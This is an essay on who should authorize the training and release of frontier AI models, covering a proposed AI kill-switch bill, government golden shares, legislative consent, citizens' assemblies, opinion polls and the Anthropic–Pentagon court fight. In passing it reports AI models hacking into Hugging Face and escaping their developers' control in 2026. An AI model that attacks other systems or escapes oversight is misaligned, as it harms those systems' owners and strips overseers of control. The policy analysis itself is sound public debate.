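In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take measures ranging from an initial slowdown of a model to a full shutdown. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop their systems, and would have to report incidents to the government.

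Congress would write this rule and the department would enforce it, but the article does not mention a penalty for refusing an order. A large fine would be important, because shutting down a popular model might cost a lab more than a small fine would.

The bill would mainly be used to reverse a release. It could also interrupt training or testing, which seems to be part of its purpose, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. It would not affect a sale or a change of mission unless the new owners ran a dangerous model. Unlike a consent rule, it would let a model run until officials noticed a problem and acted. An order would also come too late if the model's weights had already been published.

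The Commerce Department has already used an export law, without needing the new bill, to temporarily block the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. Willful violations of export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, a much harsher penalty than any in SB 53.

Beier and MacCarthy accept that the government needs some control over dangerous models, but object that the department used this power opaquely and without any standard set by Congress for AI. They argue, reasonably, that a new AI law would achieve little if officials could still bypass it with export orders. The Kill Switch Act would give officials an open legal basis for a shutdown, but they could still use export law instead unless Congress also restricted that power.

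California may seek a similar power. An expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that labs prove their shutdown mechanisms work and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down. It also proposed that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest labs.

### Government shares and directors

A government can also acquire rights inside a company. The best-known recent American example is the federal government's "golden share" in US Steel. The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the government a single special share with no claim to profits.

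The share lets the government appoint one director. The company also needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut promised investments or close certain plants. Trump personally holds the right of consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce Departments hold it afterward. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected and reportedly cited the golden share.

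A golden share in a lab could cover all four test decisions. The lab's charter could require the government's consent to a large training run, a release, a sale of control or a new mission. If managers went ahead without it, the government could ask a court to stop them.

But the government would first have to obtain the share. It had leverage over US Steel because the buyer was foreign and federal law let the president block the deal. An American lab with no foreign buyer has no similar reason to agree, unless it badly needs something else from the government, such as a contract or an export license. At founder-controlled companies, the founder would also have to agree.

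An ordinary shareholding would not necessarily give the government any control. In August 2025, the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it received no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. A little-known website, puresource-news, reported that Trump was interested in talking to industry leaders about government stakes in major AI companies. The report is weak evidence of a plan and does not describe any voting or veto rights attached to the shares. A profitable stake could also give the government the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation, because officials would earn more for the Treasury by letting a lab release its models quickly.

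A director appointed by the government could not normally block a release alone and, like the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects, could not simply follow orders. The main benefit would be information, since the director could ask about training runs and safety tests before they became public. Confidentiality duties might limit what the director could pass on to officials, so the company and the government would need to agree on those limits when they created the seat.

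A golden share modeled on US Steel's would give the decision to the president or a department, not Congress. Voters could judge the president's use of the share at the next election, but only if they knew about it, and a veto in a private meeting might never become public.

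## Should a legislature decide?

A golden share would let a president decide whether a lab may release a model. Supporters of legislative consent want an elected legislature to make that decision. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some decisions to train or release AI models impose a serious risk on everyone.
2. The people who bear such a risk should authorize it.
3. A legislature is the body entitled to authorize it for them.
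4. A company's board cannot stand in for the legislature.

If all four are true, a lab should not go ahead with such a decision until a legislature has agreed to it.

Few people defend the whole argument. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar come closest. When they announced their bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders said, according to Common Dreams, that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that people in America and throughout the world must determine it. His statement covers every premise except the third. They hold that premise only in a weak form, because their bill would have Congress create an agency to approve models.

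Many people at the labs accept the first premise, including Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore accepts the first two but suggests that the heads of AI companies may now be better placed than elected leaders to organize a worldwide deliberation on AI. Supporters of the fourth premise agree on little else. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a version of it against Anthropic in 2026, but he gave the president the role that Sanders and Casar give Congress.

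### Other industries impose risks without a vote

Carmakers and drug companies endanger strangers too, and no legislature votes on each new car or drug. This suggests the second premise is too strong.

One reply is that legislatures did authorize those risks, by passing laws on what companies must do before they sell a product. Kornbluh points out that carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, big banks and drugmakers must follow safety rules, while the AI industry has been allowed to write its own. The California and New York laws have only partly changed this.

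The possible harm is also much larger. If a release had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 80,000, roughly twice as many as die on American roads in a year. Nobody can measure such a small probability reliably, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer judge it.

These replies justify a law, but not necessarily a vote on each model. A statute that set a safety standard and required an agency to apply it would authorize the risk much as laws on medicines do. A separate vote makes more sense for a decision an earlier legislature could not have foreseen, such as the first attempt to build a system far more capable than people.

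Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. If a model would have helped researchers find a cure, some patients will die because a legislature took a year to approve the model. Most people think endangering someone requires a better reason than withholding a benefit, so this harm does not defeat the second premise, though it does count against requiring consent for models whose risks are small.

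### Whose consent?

A model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people at risk would have no say in an act of Congress. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, almost everyone in the world should have a say in almost everything.

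Even within one country, a vote is not consent in the ordinary sense. A patient can avoid an operation by refusing it, but a citizen whose side loses a vote still bears the risk. If everyone had to agree, any one person could block any model. The second premise is therefore more plausible as a demand for fair authorization than for individual consent.

Supporters can reply that authorization by one legislature is better than none, and that other countries can set conditions on what companies sell in their territory. Such conditions help with AI services but not with a model that escapes its developer's control. For the largest risks, the second premise seems to require a treaty, which legislatures in many countries would have to approve.

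### Slow, lobbied and short of expertise

Congress has a poor record on AI. It has passed none of the prominent bills on frontier models, and it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

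Legislators also struggle to get information. In August 2026, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding details from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their controls. According to Common Dreams, he said the companies' executives had failed to answer most of his questions.

A consent rule could help with this last problem, because a lab that needed a vote would have a strong reason to answer. Legislators could also rely on outside testers, as company directors do. Lobbying is harder to fix, and would probably increase if each vote were worth billions of dollars to a lab, much as the old system of special charters invited bribery.

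A legislature's slowness matters less when it is giving permission than when it is responding to an emergency. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers, someone must be able to stop it within hours, and an agency or a board can do that far better than Congress. But a law could let an agency, a board or a safety committee stop a model at any time and still require a legislature's approval to start the riskiest projects.

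Boards know more than legislators about their companies' models, and some have a public mission. OpenAI's safety committee has already delayed two releases. This makes boards a useful additional check, but it does not refute the fourth premise. Voters cannot remove OpenAI's directors or the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's.

### Competition from less accountable developers

If one country makes its labs wait, developers elsewhere may catch up, and their governments may be less answerable to the public. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, a response to a 2023 Senate hearing, argued that licensing would help China close the gap. The article also warned that compliance costs would protect large companies from new competitors, and that licensing would give the government a powerful way to make companies do what it wanted.

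How much a consent rule would slow a lab depends on what the rule covers. Suppose each approval takes two months. If only releases need approval, a lab can train its next model while it waits, so each model reaches the public two months late but the delays do not accumulate. Now suppose every training run needs approval, and the lab trains one model at a time, taking four months for each. Unless it could apply in advance, it would train two models a year instead of three and fall further behind its original schedule every year.

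A rule on releases therefore burdens the country that adopts it less than a rule on training would, but it would not cover dangerous models that a lab uses internally. A training rule would cover them, but it would be hard to sustain unless other countries with frontier labs adopted something similar. The objection is a good reason to seek an international agreement before putting strict limits on training, but a weaker argument against a release rule with a short deadline.

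### Regulators, citizens' assemblies and "public buy-in"

The main alternatives accept the first two premises but give the authorization to someone else.

| Who authorizes | Influence of the people at risk | Power to stop a release | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | They elect it, in one country | Yes | Slow |
| Regulator | They elect the legislators who create it and the president who appoints its head | Yes, under a statute | Capture by the industry or the president |
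| Citizens' assembly | They have a chance of selection | Only if a law provides it | Members do not have to answer for their decision |
| "Strong public buy-in" | Depends on how someone measures it | Only if a law provides it | No agreed test |

A regulator can hire experts and decide faster than a legislature. But Kornbluh argues that industry capture and slow procedures were already hurting American agencies before the Supreme Court let the president fire the heads of most independent ones. The Court has also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. She proposes that Congress write specific duties and firm deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, and cites hazardous waste law as a precedent. This would leave more of the decision to the legislature than ordinary delegation does, without requiring a vote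 on each model.

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen at random to study an issue and make recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, applied the idea to AI. Landemore now fears that there may not be enough time for a full global assembly, and proposes three stages:

- AI models ask a very large number of people what they want from the technology, and produce a draft "constitution" within months.
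- People discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies meet, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly confirms, amends or replaces the result.

Companies have consulted the public on a large scale. In 2022 Meta held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. The next year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. Neither project gave the public a veto over a release.

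Landemore acknowledges that the participants might be unrepresentative, that the models might distort their views, and that no court could enforce the result. The first stage would also depend on the labs, which have a direct interest in the answers. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that democratic institutions can currently govern AI-assisted deliberation well. *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and instead proposes studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

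A citizens' assembly and a legislature can work together, as they did in Ireland. The assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. An assembly on AI could similarly advise Congress. This would partly make up for legislators' lack of time, while leaving the decision with people whom voters can remove.

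The third alternative comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it within weeks, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

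The statement does not define buy-in. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the signatories would probably disagree about which. The vagueness helped people with very different politics sign, but a court could not apply the condition as it stands. A legislature's vote is one of the few ways to turn the condition into a legal rule.

### What polls show

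Opinion polls give some support to the second premise, at least in the United States.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5%: as quickly as possible |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80%: keep the rules; 9%: develop quickly |
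| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | Is the greater worry that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far? | 58%: not far enough; 21%: too far |

The table paraphrases the questions. The institute's result deserves some caution, because the institute campaigns for limits on AI and few people will object to waiting until something is "proven safe." But Gallup stated the tradeoff in its question and found even stronger support for rules. All three polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, in which models escaped their developers' control, so they may be out of date.

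The polls offer much less support for the third premise, because none of these questions was about whether Congress should vote on individual models. In the same Pew survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many Americans apparently want firm rules but do not trust the institutions that would write or follow them.

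### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested the third and fourth premises against each other. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military use banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses."

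Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address."

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

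The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws on March 3, and the company sued in two courts on March 9.

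The courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | District court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it does not work, whatever the motive |
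| Free speech claim | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it. The department's lawyers eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin also noted that, the day after the formal designation, a senior official had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and acknowledged that the department was free to choose another supplier.

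The appeals court's majority gave the department more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

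On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, which covered all federal agencies and all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

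### Is a company that refuses the government less accountable?

Hegseth was right that Anthropic's managers are not politically accountable. Voters who disliked Amodei's limits could not remove him, whereas Hegseth answers to an elected president. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

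But a refusal to sell is different from a veto, because the department could buy from a competitor, and it quickly did. A supplier has something like a veto only if nobody else can supply the product or if it can switch the product off during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do the latter. The department did depend on Claude to some extent, since it allowed itself six months to replace the model. An official testified that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission before making an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, the company had proposed a role in individual military decisions, which would be much harder to defend than a refusal to sell.

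The third premise also gives the authority to a legislature, but Hegseth is part of the executive branch. Permission for "all lawful uses" is only as restrictive as the law, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. If Anthropic had agreed to Hegseth's terms, the executive branch could have decided much of the question alone. The appeals court's majority seemed comfortable with this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. That is true of many military decisions, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

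Anthropic's refusal therefore made the government somewhat more accountable, but not the company. The department had to explain its position in public and defend it in two courts, and Congress learned of a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed private. This benefit depends on companies being able to refuse without being ruined. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Suppliers in that position will probably agree quietly, and legislators may never hear of the terms.

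Hegseth also had a more accountable way to try to force Anthropic to comply. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act partly to make unwilling companies supply the government. It is unclear whether the act can make a company drop its contract terms, but a court could have decided that without deciding whether Anthropic was a security threat.

If Congress passed a law allowing either use under stated conditions, Anthropic could still decline the work, but it could no longer argue that the law had not caught up with the technology. If Congress banned both uses, the department could not demand them as lawful uses. Until Congress does one or the other, a company's refusal is a reasonable temporary limit, provided the government can buy from someone else.
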